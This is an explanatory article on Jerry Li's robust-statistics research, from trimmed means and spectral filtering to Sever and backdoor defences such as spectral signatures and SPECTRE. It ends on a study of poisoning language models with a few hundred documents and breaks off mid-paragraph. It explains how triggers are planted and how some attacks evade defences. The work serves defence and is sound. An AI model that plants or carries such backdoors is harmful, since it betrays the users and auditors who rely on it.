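# Jerry Li on robust statistics as a basis for trustworthy machine learning

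## Jerry Li's approach and the basic problem of corrupted data

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate properties of a distribution, such as its average, when some of the data are corrupt. The corruption may come from a broken sensor, careless record-keeping, or an opponent who tampers with the data. The field goes back to work by John Tukey, Peter Huber and other statisticians in the 1960s and 1970s. Over the past decade computer scientists have revived it by asking whether a computer can produce a robust estimate in reasonable time when every data point is a list of thousands of numbers.

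Jerry Li is one of those computer scientists. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 2018 under Ankur Moitra with the thesis *Principled approaches to robust machine learning and beyond*, went on to Microsoft Research in Redmond, and is now an associate professor at the University of Washington. His name is common, but the thesis gives it in full as Jerry Zheng Li, and his home page lists his papers. In 2026 he shared the Gödel Prize, a yearly award for theoretical computer science papers, with Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart. According to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science department, Li did his part of the winning work as a doctoral student and as an intern at Microsoft.

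### Li's texts and his stated aim

Li has not set out his views in one place, so a reader has to piece them together from talks, an essay and lecture notes. His 2019 talk *Adversarial Machine Learning* surveyed robust statistics alongside two problems of neural networks: data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change the trained model, and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A 2020 talk, "Algorithmic Aspects of Secure Machine Learning", was part of a security session at Microsoft Research's *Frontiers in Machine Learning*. The essay *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (2021), which he wrote with the five other prize-winners, explains their main result for a general computer science audience. In August 2025 he looked back on the field in "A decade of algorithmic robust statistics", a talk at JSM (2025), the Joint Statistical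 Meetings. The fullest source is the lecture notes he put online for courses in 2019 and 2025.

Li's aim, according to the abstract of the 2019 talk, is to develop "provably robust algorithms for these problems, which still perform well in practice". A proof of robustness has to cover every adversary within a stated budget, including ones nobody has thought of yet. On the page of his 2019 course, *Robustness in Machine Learning*, Li sets the same goal of sound theory that transfers to practice, and adds in brackets "though we will often fall short of this task". In his thesis, he had already tested defences against poisoned training data on both real and synthetic data sets.

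In 2019 Li gave eight of nineteen lectures to robust statistics, seven to neural networks and four to privacy. In *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025), no lecture title mentions neural networks, and the closest topic is one session on robust optimisation and supervised learning. In the course description, Li replaced the remark about practice with links between robust statistics and other parts of theoretical computer science, such as differential privacy and the study of which problems are hard even to approximate. The open problems in the course's last set of notes, *Lecture 18* (2025), concern sample sizes, privacy, computational hardness and quantum learning.

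The second course has a narrower title, and the theory had grown enough by then to fill a term by itself, so the syllabus does not prove that Li had turned away from practice. Both course descriptions begin with nearly the same sentence, about machine learning taking on more sensitive tasks with noisier data. Li also lists the science of large foundation models among his current interests on his home page.

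### Three questions before any algorithm

Li writes in the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) that robustness "can mean a million things to a million people". He narrows it down by asking what kinds of corruption can occur, what we know about the uncorrupted data, and what we want to recover.

Corruption can enter at training time, at test time or in the modelling of the problem. Textbooks often treat it as random noise added to each measurement. Li mostly studies the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the errors to do the most damage. He divides this case into gross corruption, where a fraction of the points is arbitrarily wrong, and constrained corruption, where every point may be wrong but only in some restricted way. Robust statistics deals with gross corruption, while adversarial examples are closer to constrained corruption.

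The second question matters most, because nothing can be recovered without assumptions about the clean data. Suppose a data set holds 95 zeros and five values of 1,000, and up to 5% of it may be corrupt. The true distribution may always be zero, and an adversary planted the five large values. Or the data may be clean and come from a distribution that produces 1,000 one time in twenty, and so has a mean of 50. No algorithm can tell these explanations apart, because both produce the same data, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number can push the two possible means as far apart as one likes. Ruling out one explanation requires an assumption, such as a limit on how widely clean data spread. Assuming more structure makes it possible to recover more, but the resulting theorem fits fewer real situations. Li says the right balance depends on the domain.

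An adversary will always destroy some information, so one has to choose what to recover and how to measure the error. Li starts with robust mean estimation, which is recovering the average of the uncorrupted distribution from corrupted samples. He measures error as the ordinary distance between the estimate and the true mean.

The standard model of the adversary, as Li defines it in the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), works like this:

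1. Nature draws n independent points from the clean distribution.
2. An adversary inspects all of them.
3. The adversary replaces a fraction ε of the points with anything at all.
4. The statistician receives the resulting set in arbitrary order, with no marks on the altered points.

The number ε is the corruption fraction. This adversary is strong because it can delete good points as well as insert bad ones. It also sees the data before acting, so even the points it leaves alone are no longer independent, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out. In Huber's older, weaker model, the adversary can only add points and must fix their distribution before seeing any data. Li tells his students that seeing the data first makes essentially no difference for almost all results in the field. One of the exceptions comes from a 2023 paper on the related task of testing a mean, which Li wrote with Clément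 Canonne, Samuel Hopkins, Allen Liu and Shyam Narayanan, and whose title refers to "sharp separations" between the two kinds of adversary.

### One dimension: the median and the trimmed mean

An adversary who can change even one data point can shift the ordinary average by any amount. In a sample of 1,000 numbers, for example, raising one value by a million raises the average by 1,000.

The median does much better. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ and ε = 0.05, the adversary's best move is to take 5% of the points from the lower half and put them far out on the upper side. The median of the corrupted data is then the 55th percentile of the original data. A Gaussian has density of about 1/(σ√(2π)) near its centre, so passing an extra fraction ε of the data moves the median by about √(2π)·ε·σ, which is 0.125σ here. This error is the same whether the outliers lie ten standard deviations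 away or ten million. Li's theorem shows that when the data are randomly sampled, on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to keep the error at this level with high probability.

More data will not reduce the error much further. Two Gaussians whose means are 0.125σ apart overlap in all but about 5% of their mass, so an adversary who can corrupt 5% of the samples can make samples from one look like samples from the other. Any estimator must then be off by at least half that gap in one of the two cases. The median's error is within a factor of two of the best possible, and only a smaller corrupted fraction ε would lower that minimum. Once ε reaches one half, the bad points can be made indistinguishable from the good ones, and no method works.

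Assuming Gaussian data is a strong assumption, though. If we know only that the variance is at most σ², the distribution may be lopsided, and the median can then differ from the mean even without corruption. Li therefore uses a trimmed mean, which discards the top 2ε and bottom 2ε share of the points and averages the rest. His analysis uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share σ²/t² of the clean data can lie further than t from the mean. Nearly all clean points therefore lie within a distance of order σ/√ε of the mean, and so does any outlier that remains after trimming. A share ε of points, each displaced by σ/√ε, moves the average by about ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε. Losing good points to trimming adds an error of about the same size.

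At ε = 0.05, the square root of ε is about 0.22, before constants. The relative gap to the Gaussian case widens as the data get cleaner. Reducing the corruption by a factor of 100 reduces the median's error by the same factor under the Gaussian assumption, but it reduces the bound for the trimmed mean by only a factor of 10.

No algorithm can beat the √ε rate, for the same reason as in the puzzle of the 95 zeros. A variance limit of σ² stops the adversary from using arbitrarily large values, but it still allows a clean distribution with a share ε of its mass at σ/√ε and the rest at zero. This distribution has mean σ√ε, yet an adversary who corrupts a share ε of the data can make it indistinguishable from one that is always zero. If the clean data have bounded k-th moments (a limit on the average k-th power of the distance from the mean), the error scales like ε to the power 1 − 1/k, which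 gives √ε at k = 2 and approaches ε as k grows.

### Why high dimension was hard

In machine learning, a data point such as an image or a genetic record typically lies in a space of d dimensions, with d in the thousands. If the clean data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the best achievable error is still of order ε, whatever the dimension. For decades nobody knew a practical algorithm that achieved this error, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) explains why.

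The obvious method, taking the median of each coordinate separately, can give an error that grows with the square root of the dimension d. When ε = 0.05, each median may be off by as much as 0.125σ. These errors combine as the square root of a sum of squares, so the total error is at most 0.125σ·√d, or 12.5σ at d = 10,000. A crude attack can cause more than half of that. If the adversary replaces a random 5% of the points with points that are huge in every coordinate, each median shifts by about 0.066σ and the whole estimate by 6.6σ. The estimate is then useless, because the estimated Gaussian has almost no overlap with the true one.

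Throwing out distant points fails too, because in high dimension clean points are themselves far from the mean. Almost all of them lie at a distance close to σ√d, or 100σ at d = 10,000, so they form a thin shell around the mean. A cut-off below 100σ would throw out nearly everything. The adversary can put all the outliers at one spot on the shell, where their distance from the mean is ordinary. If 5% of the data is displaced by 100σ in one shared direction, the average shifts by 5σ. These outliers can be identified by their shared direction, but not by testing each point separately. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also has an error that grows with √d.

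Tukey proposed an accurate estimator, the Tukey median, in 1975. It scores each candidate centre by the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, then picks the candidate with the highest score. This works because each cut divides the data along a single direction, where the one-dimensional argument still holds. For ε = 0.05 and plentiful data, Li's bound on the error is about 0.39σ, whether the data have ten dimensions or ten thousand. However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In 2021 Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no moderate-sized data set with more than six dimensions for which anyone had computed it.

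Li describes a second method that is accurate but, like the first, requires too much computation. It uses resilience, a notion from Jacob Steinhardt, Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant. A data set is resilient if deleting any small fraction of its points barely moves its mean. If the clean data are resilient, one can search for any resilient subset containing a fraction 1 − ε of the points and report its mean. That subset and the clean data share most of their points, so both means lie close to the mean of the shared points and therefore close to each other. The argument doesn't need Gaussian data, but for 1,000 points and ε = 0.05 there are about 10⁸⁵ subsets to try. Samuel Hopkins and Li later gave evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for the most precise versions of the resilience check. Their result doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for the coarser level of precision, an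 error of order √ε.

The available estimators were therefore either impossible to run in practice or had what Li, in the Allen School's account, calls "useless error guarantees in high dimensions". In the abstract of an earlier Microsoft talk, *Efficient Algorithms for High Dimensional Robust Learning*, he asked, "is high-dimensional robust estimation even possible, algorithmically?" The six prize-winners had shown in 2016 that it is, and Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently reached a similar result at the same time, with weaker guarantees for Gaussian data. The more practical of the prize-winners' two algorithms, filtering, repeatedly removes the points that lie farthest out in the direction where the data spread too widely.

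## Spectral signatures, filtering and robust training

Filtering works because outliers cannot move an average far without also increasing the variance in some direction. In the earlier example, the adversary puts 5% of the points at one spot, 100σ from the true mean, which shifts the average by 5σ. Variance depends on squared distance, so in the direction of the outliers it rises from σ² to about 476σ². The adversary can make the outliers less conspicuous by moving them closer, but then they shift the average less. In general, if a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by a distance s, it adds roughly s²/ε to the variance in that direction, and more if the outliers are scattered. At ε = 0.05, a shift of one standard deviation adds about 20 times the normal variance.

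The covariance matrix records how much the data vary in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction of greatest spread, which a computer can find quickly even in thousands of dimensions. Outliers that shift the mean far must make the largest eigenvalue unusually large, an effect Li calls a spectral signature in the University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025).

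### A bound that doubles as a test

Li states the bound in the University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025), the notes for his fifth lecture. The units are chosen so that the clean distribution has variance at most 1 in every direction. Li assumes that the uncorrupted sample has variance at most 2 in every direction, which leaves room for sampling noise. The adversary then replaces a share ε of the points. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the corrupted data, their average differs from the average of the uncorrupted sample by at most

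(2√ε + √(ελ)) / (1 − ε).

The first term covers the good points the adversary deleted. Because good points have limited variance, losing a share ε of them shifts the average only by order √ε. The second term covers the planted points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a share ε of the data can shift the average by at most √ε times the standard deviation of the whole data set in the direction of the shift. That standard deviation is at most √λ.

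Anyone who has the corrupted data and an upper limit on ε can compute this bound. At ε = 0.05, it is about 0.8 when λ = 2 and about 2.8 when λ = 100. An eigenvalue of 2 is within the normal range, so the average is then safe to use, with an error of at most about 0.8, whatever the adversary did. A large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the average is wrong, since outliers placed symmetrically on both sides would increase the variance without shifting the average. But the good points cannot have caused such a large variance, so the direction in which it occurs shows where to look for outliers.

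The assumption about the uncorrupted sample can fail when all we know is that the distribution has bounded variance, because a few extreme but genuine points can push the sample's variance far above 2. Li therefore counts the most extreme genuine points as outliers. With on the order of d·log d/ε samples in d dimensions, the bound then applies to the remaining points.

### The filter step by step

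Li's filter gives each point a weight, which expresses how far the algorithm trusts it:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Compute the weighted average, the weighted covariance matrix and its largest eigenvalue λ.
3. If λ is at most 11, stop and report the weighted average.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average, measured only along the direction of greatest spread.
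5. Reduce each weight in proportion to the score, so that the point with the highest score drops to zero, and return to step 2.

The filter does not identify which points are bad, and it reduces the weight of good ones too. It is safe because it removes more total weight from the bad points than from the good ones. Suppose ε = 0.05 and λ = 100 in the first round. The weighted scores add up to λ, because λ is the average squared distance along that direction. The good points contribute at most 2 from their own variance, plus the squared distance between their average and the current one. The bound limits that distance to 2.8, so its square is at most about 8. The good points therefore account for at most 10 of the 100, and the outliers for at least 90. Each point's weight falls in proportion to its score, so the outliers lose at least nine times as much total weight as the good points.

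The margin shrinks as λ falls. When the spread is close to normal, the good points might account for most of the scores, so Li stops at 11 rather than 2. Until then, the outliers lose more weight than the good points in every round. The outliers started with a share ε of the total weight, so the good points can never lose more than that. Each round also reduces at least one point's weight to zero, so the filter stops after at most 2εn + 1 rounds, or 1,001 rounds for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05.

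When the filter stops, the error is of order √ε, regardless of the dimension. With a stopping value of 11, and allowing for the weight removed from good points, Li's bound at ε = 0.05 is about 1.9 standard deviations, which is loose. Li's proof covers corruption fractions up to about 0.134.

Each round of the filter needs only an approximate top eigenvector, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the data set to compute. But the filter examines one direction at a time, so an adversary who spreads the outliers over many perpendicular directions can force it to run for many rounds, though they can't make it return a wrong answer.

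The 2016 algorithms of the six prize-winners and of Lai, Rao and Vempala were the first efficient ones with guarantees of this kind, and they estimated the covariance as well as the mean. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) write that these algorithms relied on convex relaxations or intricate spectral procedures, which prompted simpler filters. They analyze four such reweighting methods for corruption fractions up to just under one third.

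### Smaller errors for Gaussian data

For Gaussian data, an error close to ε is possible instead of √ε, but the filter described above does not achieve it. If 5% of the points lie at one spot only 4σ from the mean, they shift the average by 0.2σ and raise the variance to about 1.7. This is well below the stopping value of 11, so the filter does nothing. Lowering the stopping value would not help, because the good points contribute about 1.0 of the 1.7 and the outliers about 0.7, so the filter would remove more good weight than bad.

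Li's *Efficient filtering from spectral signatures for Gaussian data* (University of Washington, 2025) solves this by filtering only the 2ε share of points with the highest scores. In the example, that top tenth consists of the outliers, which still contribute 0.7, and the most extreme good points, which contribute about 0.3. This works because Gaussian data rarely lie far from the mean. Li's *Stronger spectral signatures for Gaussian datasets* (University of Washington, 2025) proves that no small group of good points can have a large variance in any direction.

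The resulting error is of order ε·√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, that is 0.09 at ε = 0.05, compared with 0.22 for √ε, and 0.0003 at ε = 0.0001, compared with 0.01. The proof assumes that the covariance of the clean data is known, because the algorithm has to recognise very small departures from it. But the data need not be exactly Gaussian. *Robust Statistics* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026) explains that if the true distribution differs from a Gaussian in at most a fraction ε of its mass, the difference can be treated as corruption, and the same guarantee applies up to a constant factor.

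### From averages to training

*Robust optimization* (2025), Li's University of Washington notes for lecture 17, is subtitled "robust mean estimation is all you need". Training a model means looking for parameters that make the average loss on the data small. Each training example has a gradient, a vector showing how its loss would change with each parameter. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the parameters against the average gradient until that average is close to zero. A few planted examples can distort the average gradient, as they can any other average.

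One defence, robust gradient descent, replaces the ordinary average of the gradients with a robust one at every step. If each estimated gradient is within α of the true one, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), training ends within a distance of order α of the best parameters. Adarsh Prasad, Arun Sai Suggala, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Pradeep Ravikumar independently developed a method of this kind. Li considers robust gradient descent typically slow in practice because every step must process the gradients of the whole data set.

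The alternative is to train as usual, filter afterwards and retrain. After training, the average gradient of the current data is zero. The next step is one round of filtering, based on the spread of the gradients. If the spread is normal, the average gradient is close to that of the clean data, which must therefore also be near zero, so the model is nearly as good a solution for the clean data. If the spread is too large, the filter removes more bad examples than good, and training starts again on the rest. The theory allows for many repetitions, but Li reports that a few seem to be enough in practice.

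### Sever and its experiments

Li developed the second method, *Sever* (2019), with Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Jacob Steinhardt and Stewart. It removes whole examples instead of lowering their weights. The algorithm draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and deletes every example above it. An example's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score, and on average the algorithm removes more bad examples than good ones.

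They tested a simpler version that deletes the highest-scoring examples, a fixed share each time, for a set number of rounds. They used ridge regression, a standard linear method, to predict the activity of drug molecules from 3,084 training examples with 410 features each. They also used a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to recognise spam in emails from Enron, with 4,137 training examples of 5,116 features each. The six baselines were ordinary training with no defence, four rules that delete examples with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients, and RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and keeps the best.

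On the drug data with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. Most baselines did worse than no defence at all because the planted examples looked ordinary by their criteria, so they mostly deleted good data. On the spam data with only 1% outliers, Sever misclassified at most 7.3% of test emails under any attack, while the baselines reached 13.4% to 20.5%. The error without corruption was 3%, so Sever prevented most of the damage.

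With 3% of outliers in the spam data, Sever's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. Sever missed some planted emails at first because the model classified them correctly, so their gradient was zero. They became harmful and detectable only after Sever had deleted the others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused problems.

The experiments tested the defence under easier conditions than the theory assumes. The attacker could add examples but not delete any, and the number of examples that Sever removed depended on the true corruption fraction, which a real defender would have to guess. The team also tuned the models on uncorrupted data.

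### What the theorem leaves open for neural networks

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe Sever as able to handle neural networks, but they ran no experiments on them. Their theorem covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. It guarantees, with probability at least 9/10, parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss is small, of order σ√ε, where σ measures the spread of the clean gradients. If the loss is convex, the model is then close to the best one. For a neural network, the theorem does not rule out a poor local minimum or a saddle point (where the loss is flat but not minimal), because the gradient is small there too.

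Sever's guarantee also rests on conditions that are hard to check. At every parameter setting the training might visit, the gradients of one fixed group containing at least a share 1 − ε of the examples must have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average close to the true gradient. The paper proves that this holds for sufficiently smooth losses if the number of examples is on the order of d/ε, up to logarithms and other factors, where d is now the number of parameters. For a network with 10 million parameters and ε = 0.01, d/ε is a billion examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Sever may well work with fewer examples, though this proof would not cover that case.

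Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data sets often have very large variance in a few directions and small variance in many others. The guarantee depends on the largest variance, so those few directions are enough to make it weak. They suggest learning features that avoid the problem, perhaps from a data set known to be free of outliers.

### The limits of efficient algorithms

Some gaps remain even when every assumption holds. Li ended his 2025 course with a list of them, *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (University of Washington, 2025), and researchers have since made progress on parts of it.

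The first problem is how many samples are needed when only the variance is bounded. Efficient algorithms seemed to need about d·log d/ε samples, although d/ε are enough without corruption, and Li asked whether the logarithm is necessary. Oliveira and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it is not. Their result is in a weighted form, which puts weights on the points instead of choosing a single good subset, and this is enough for a reweighting algorithm.

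The second gap is larger. If the clean data have bounded fourth moments, the best possible error is of order ε^(3/4), but known efficient algorithms in general reach only √ε. At ε = 0.01, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The University of Washington's *Robust statistics via Sum-of-Squares* (2025) attributes the gap to the difficulty of finding the direction in which the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is largest, which a better filter would have to do. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, whereas an eigenvector gives the direction when the distances are squared.

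Sum-of-squares methods can avoid this limit for some distributions. They search for an algebraic proof that the fourth or higher moments are bounded in every direction at once. Such proofs exist for Gaussian data, and in 2025 Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Ankit Pensia and Stefan Tiegel showed that they exist for every distribution with tails as light as a Gaussian's. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) adds efficient algorithms with error below √ε for log-concave distributions, which include uniform and exponential distributions.

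Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, gave the first efficient algorithm that beats an error of √ε assuming only bounded fourth moments. Its error is of order ε^(3/4)·d^(1/8), which improves on √ε when ε is below about 1/√d. At ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000 the error is 0.075 instead of 0.1, and the advantage disappears at 10,000 dimensions. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but must solve a very large optimisation problem, so for now it matters mainly to theory. Li had asked for a proof that no efficient algorithm can beat √ε, which is now possible only for larger corruption fractions.

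Sparse problems show a different kind of gap. Suppose only k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero. On the order of k·log d samples are enough when the data is uncorrupted, but efficient algorithms seem to need on the order of k²·log d when it is corrupted, which is 50 times as many for k = 50. Li finds it peculiar that robustness itself seems to create this gap, since the uncorrupted problem has none. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) speeds up the computation, but the number of samples it uses still grows with k². Li also asked whether an efficient algorithm can estimate a sparse mean from few samples while keeping each person's data private, which still appears to be an open question.

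Li wanted more examples of gaps that robustness creates, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) gives one in estimating the average of the original sample, before the adversary changed it. The evidence for this gap is indirect, as it is for sparse means, because researchers have proved only that certain broad classes of algorithms fail, not that every efficient algorithm does.

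Such evidence has misled researchers before. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe a problem of recovering a hidden signal in p dimensions. One of these methods, the statistical query framework, predicts that the problem requires at least p³ samples, but a simple spectral algorithm solves it with about p². *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports that the low-degree method, which tests whether simple polynomials of the data can solve a problem, also gives the wrong prediction for finding a low-dimensional subspace in data with outliers.

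## Backdoors and data poisoning in neural networks

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a few pixels of a certain colour. In his notes *Lecture 15* (2019), Li defines a successful attack as one where the trained model has good accuracy on clean inputs but bad accuracy on the same inputs once the attacker adds the trigger. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong answer, for example by making the model classify any plane with the trigger as a bird.

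Because of the first condition, a guarantee like Sever's, which concerns the average loss on clean data, offers little protection. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried existing robust training methods in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found that they did not reliably identify the planted examples.

### Why networks learn backdoors

Li calls backdoor attacks trivial against a network trained in the ordinary way. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. Li attributes the attack's success to deep networks' ability to memorise their training data. A planted picture of a plane with the label "bird" still looks like a plane, so the network can fit the label only by learning that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Its learned representation, the vector of numbers it computes before its final decision, must therefore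 amplify the trigger. The network then amplifies the trigger in new images too, and misclassifies them.

This argument is heuristic, but it has a testable consequence. If the network amplifies the trigger, the planted examples should form a separate group among the representations, even when the images look ordinary. If that group is far enough from the rest, it produces a spectral signature.

### The 2018 defence

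Tran, Li and Mądry turned this idea into a defence. Their attacker knows the training data, the network's architecture and the training method, but the user does the training. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Compute the representations of all training examples with one label.
3. Subtract their average and find the direction of greatest spread.
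4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the user expects.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one round of filtering with a fixed number of deletions. The user does not know which label the attacker chose, so the algorithm deletes examples from every label. With ten labels and a limit of 500 poisoned examples, it deletes 7,500 examples, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

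The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The team added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Without the defence, the networks put between 74% and 99.9% of the triggered test images in the attacker's class. Their accuracy on clean images was 92% to 93%, the same as without an attack.

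In 9 of the 16 main runs, the defence removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the network put triggered images in the attacker's class at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same procedure failed on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak to detect, so the defence depends on the network amplifying the trigger.

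### Where the proof stops

The theorem behind the defence concerns two groups of points, clean and poisoned, each with variance at most σ² in every direction. The poisoned group makes up a share ε of the total, and the two means are a distance Δ apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the means. If Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, the added variance is large enough that the direction of greatest variance must point largely along that line. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many points from either group can fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. At ε = 0.05, the theorem requires the means to be at least about 11σ apart.

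There is no proof that training a network produces such a gap. The paper's measurements also suggest that the defence worked in cases the theorem does not cover. When the team added 500 images of cars labelled "cat", the average representation moved by 7.3, which puts the clean and poisoned means about 81 apart. That is at most 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clean cats in their direction of greatest spread, whereas the theorem requires 8.1 times at this poisoning rate. The defence still left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in the main runs. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

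A year later, in *Lecture 15*, Li presented the method as a connection to robust statistics that "should not be claimed to be a full defense", and added that it was unclear whether any well-vetted defence existed yet.

Two of the four peer reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, had similar doubts. They asked what would happen if a clean class contained distinct subgroups, or if the attacker tried to get around the defence (NeurIPS, 2018). Tran and colleagues partly answered the first question in the final paper by merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets". The defence still left at most 6 poisoned images in any run. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

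### SPECTRE

Li's future colleagues at the University of Washington took the next step. In the lecture slides for *CSE 493s/599s Lecture 1*, Oh (2025) recalls that the team's research goal was to "make Jerry's algorithm fail" in order to justify a more sophisticated one. Oh notes that 250 to 500 poisoned images are a lot and that the triggers were very strong.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with trucks labelled as deer and a single pixel as the trigger. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the final network classified as deer.

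| Poisoned images | No defence | 2018 defence | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the 2018 defence made matters worse, because it deleted clean images of deer and kept the poisoned images of trucks. Pictures of deer differ in many ways, and some of these natural differences produce more variance than the trigger does, so the direction of greatest variance has little to do with the attack.

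SPECTRE first reduces the representations to fewer dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust estimator developed by the six Gödel Prize winners, and whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean part has about the same variance in every direction. Natural variation in the clean data then no longer hides the poisoned group. An ordinary covariance estimate works less well because the poisoned points distort it.

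The final step uses outlier scores from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). Quantum entropy scores measure each point's distance from the mean in all directions, with more weight on directions that have more variance. Weighting all directions equally would dilute a signal confined to a few of them, and using only the direction of greatest variance would miss any signal outside it. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by total distance left 3, and quantum entropy scoring left none.

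SPECTRE's proof also doesn't cover its experiments. The theorem for the robust estimator assumes Gaussian clean data and on the order of d²/ε² samples. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore has to reduce the dimension first. No fixed number of dimensions worked in all the experiments, so Hayase and colleagues choose the number with a heuristic. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a first theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, but only in a simplified setting.

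Results on other data are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples well on a data set of house numbers, but on another image set its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

### Is a trigger an outlier?

Mądry himself later questioned the premise that poisoned examples are outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc, Mądry and colleagues argue that a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. For example, adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture of another animal makes a network more likely to classify it as a deer, so antlers work like a trigger even though nobody tampered with the data. An algorithm that sees only the training set cannot distinguish a natural feature from one an attacker planted.

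The argument resembles the puzzle of the 95 zeros and five large values, which could be settled only by assuming something about the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that hardly any formal description of the clean distribution exists for photographs. They classify the 2018 defence and SPECTRE as defences that assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned examples are separated in the representation.

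That assumption can fail, because attackers who design a backdoor with such defences in mind can get past them. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the 2018 method found no poisoned images in most tests.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. Their algorithm's guarantee is again conditional, since it requires this assumption.

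All these defences also need the training data. An auditor who downloads a finished model often has only its weights, the numbers set during training. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for auditing language models in this situation. In its tests, ranking candidate strings by how often each one set off the planted behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found it. The defender is in an even worse position if the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but contains a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use.

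Researchers still use the 2018 method as a starting point. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code, and the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the defences that clean the training data.

### A few documents among billions of words

Even if a network separates clean and poisoned examples perfectly, the separation may not show up in the variance. Suppose the clean representations have variance 1 in every direction. If a fraction ε of the points are poisoned and lie at a distance Δ from the clean mean, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. This exceeds the clean variance only if Δ is greater than 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 4.6 at ε = 0.05 and 1,000 at ε = 0.000001.

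Such small fractions matter for language models, which train on enormous amounts of text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets dilute an attack. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

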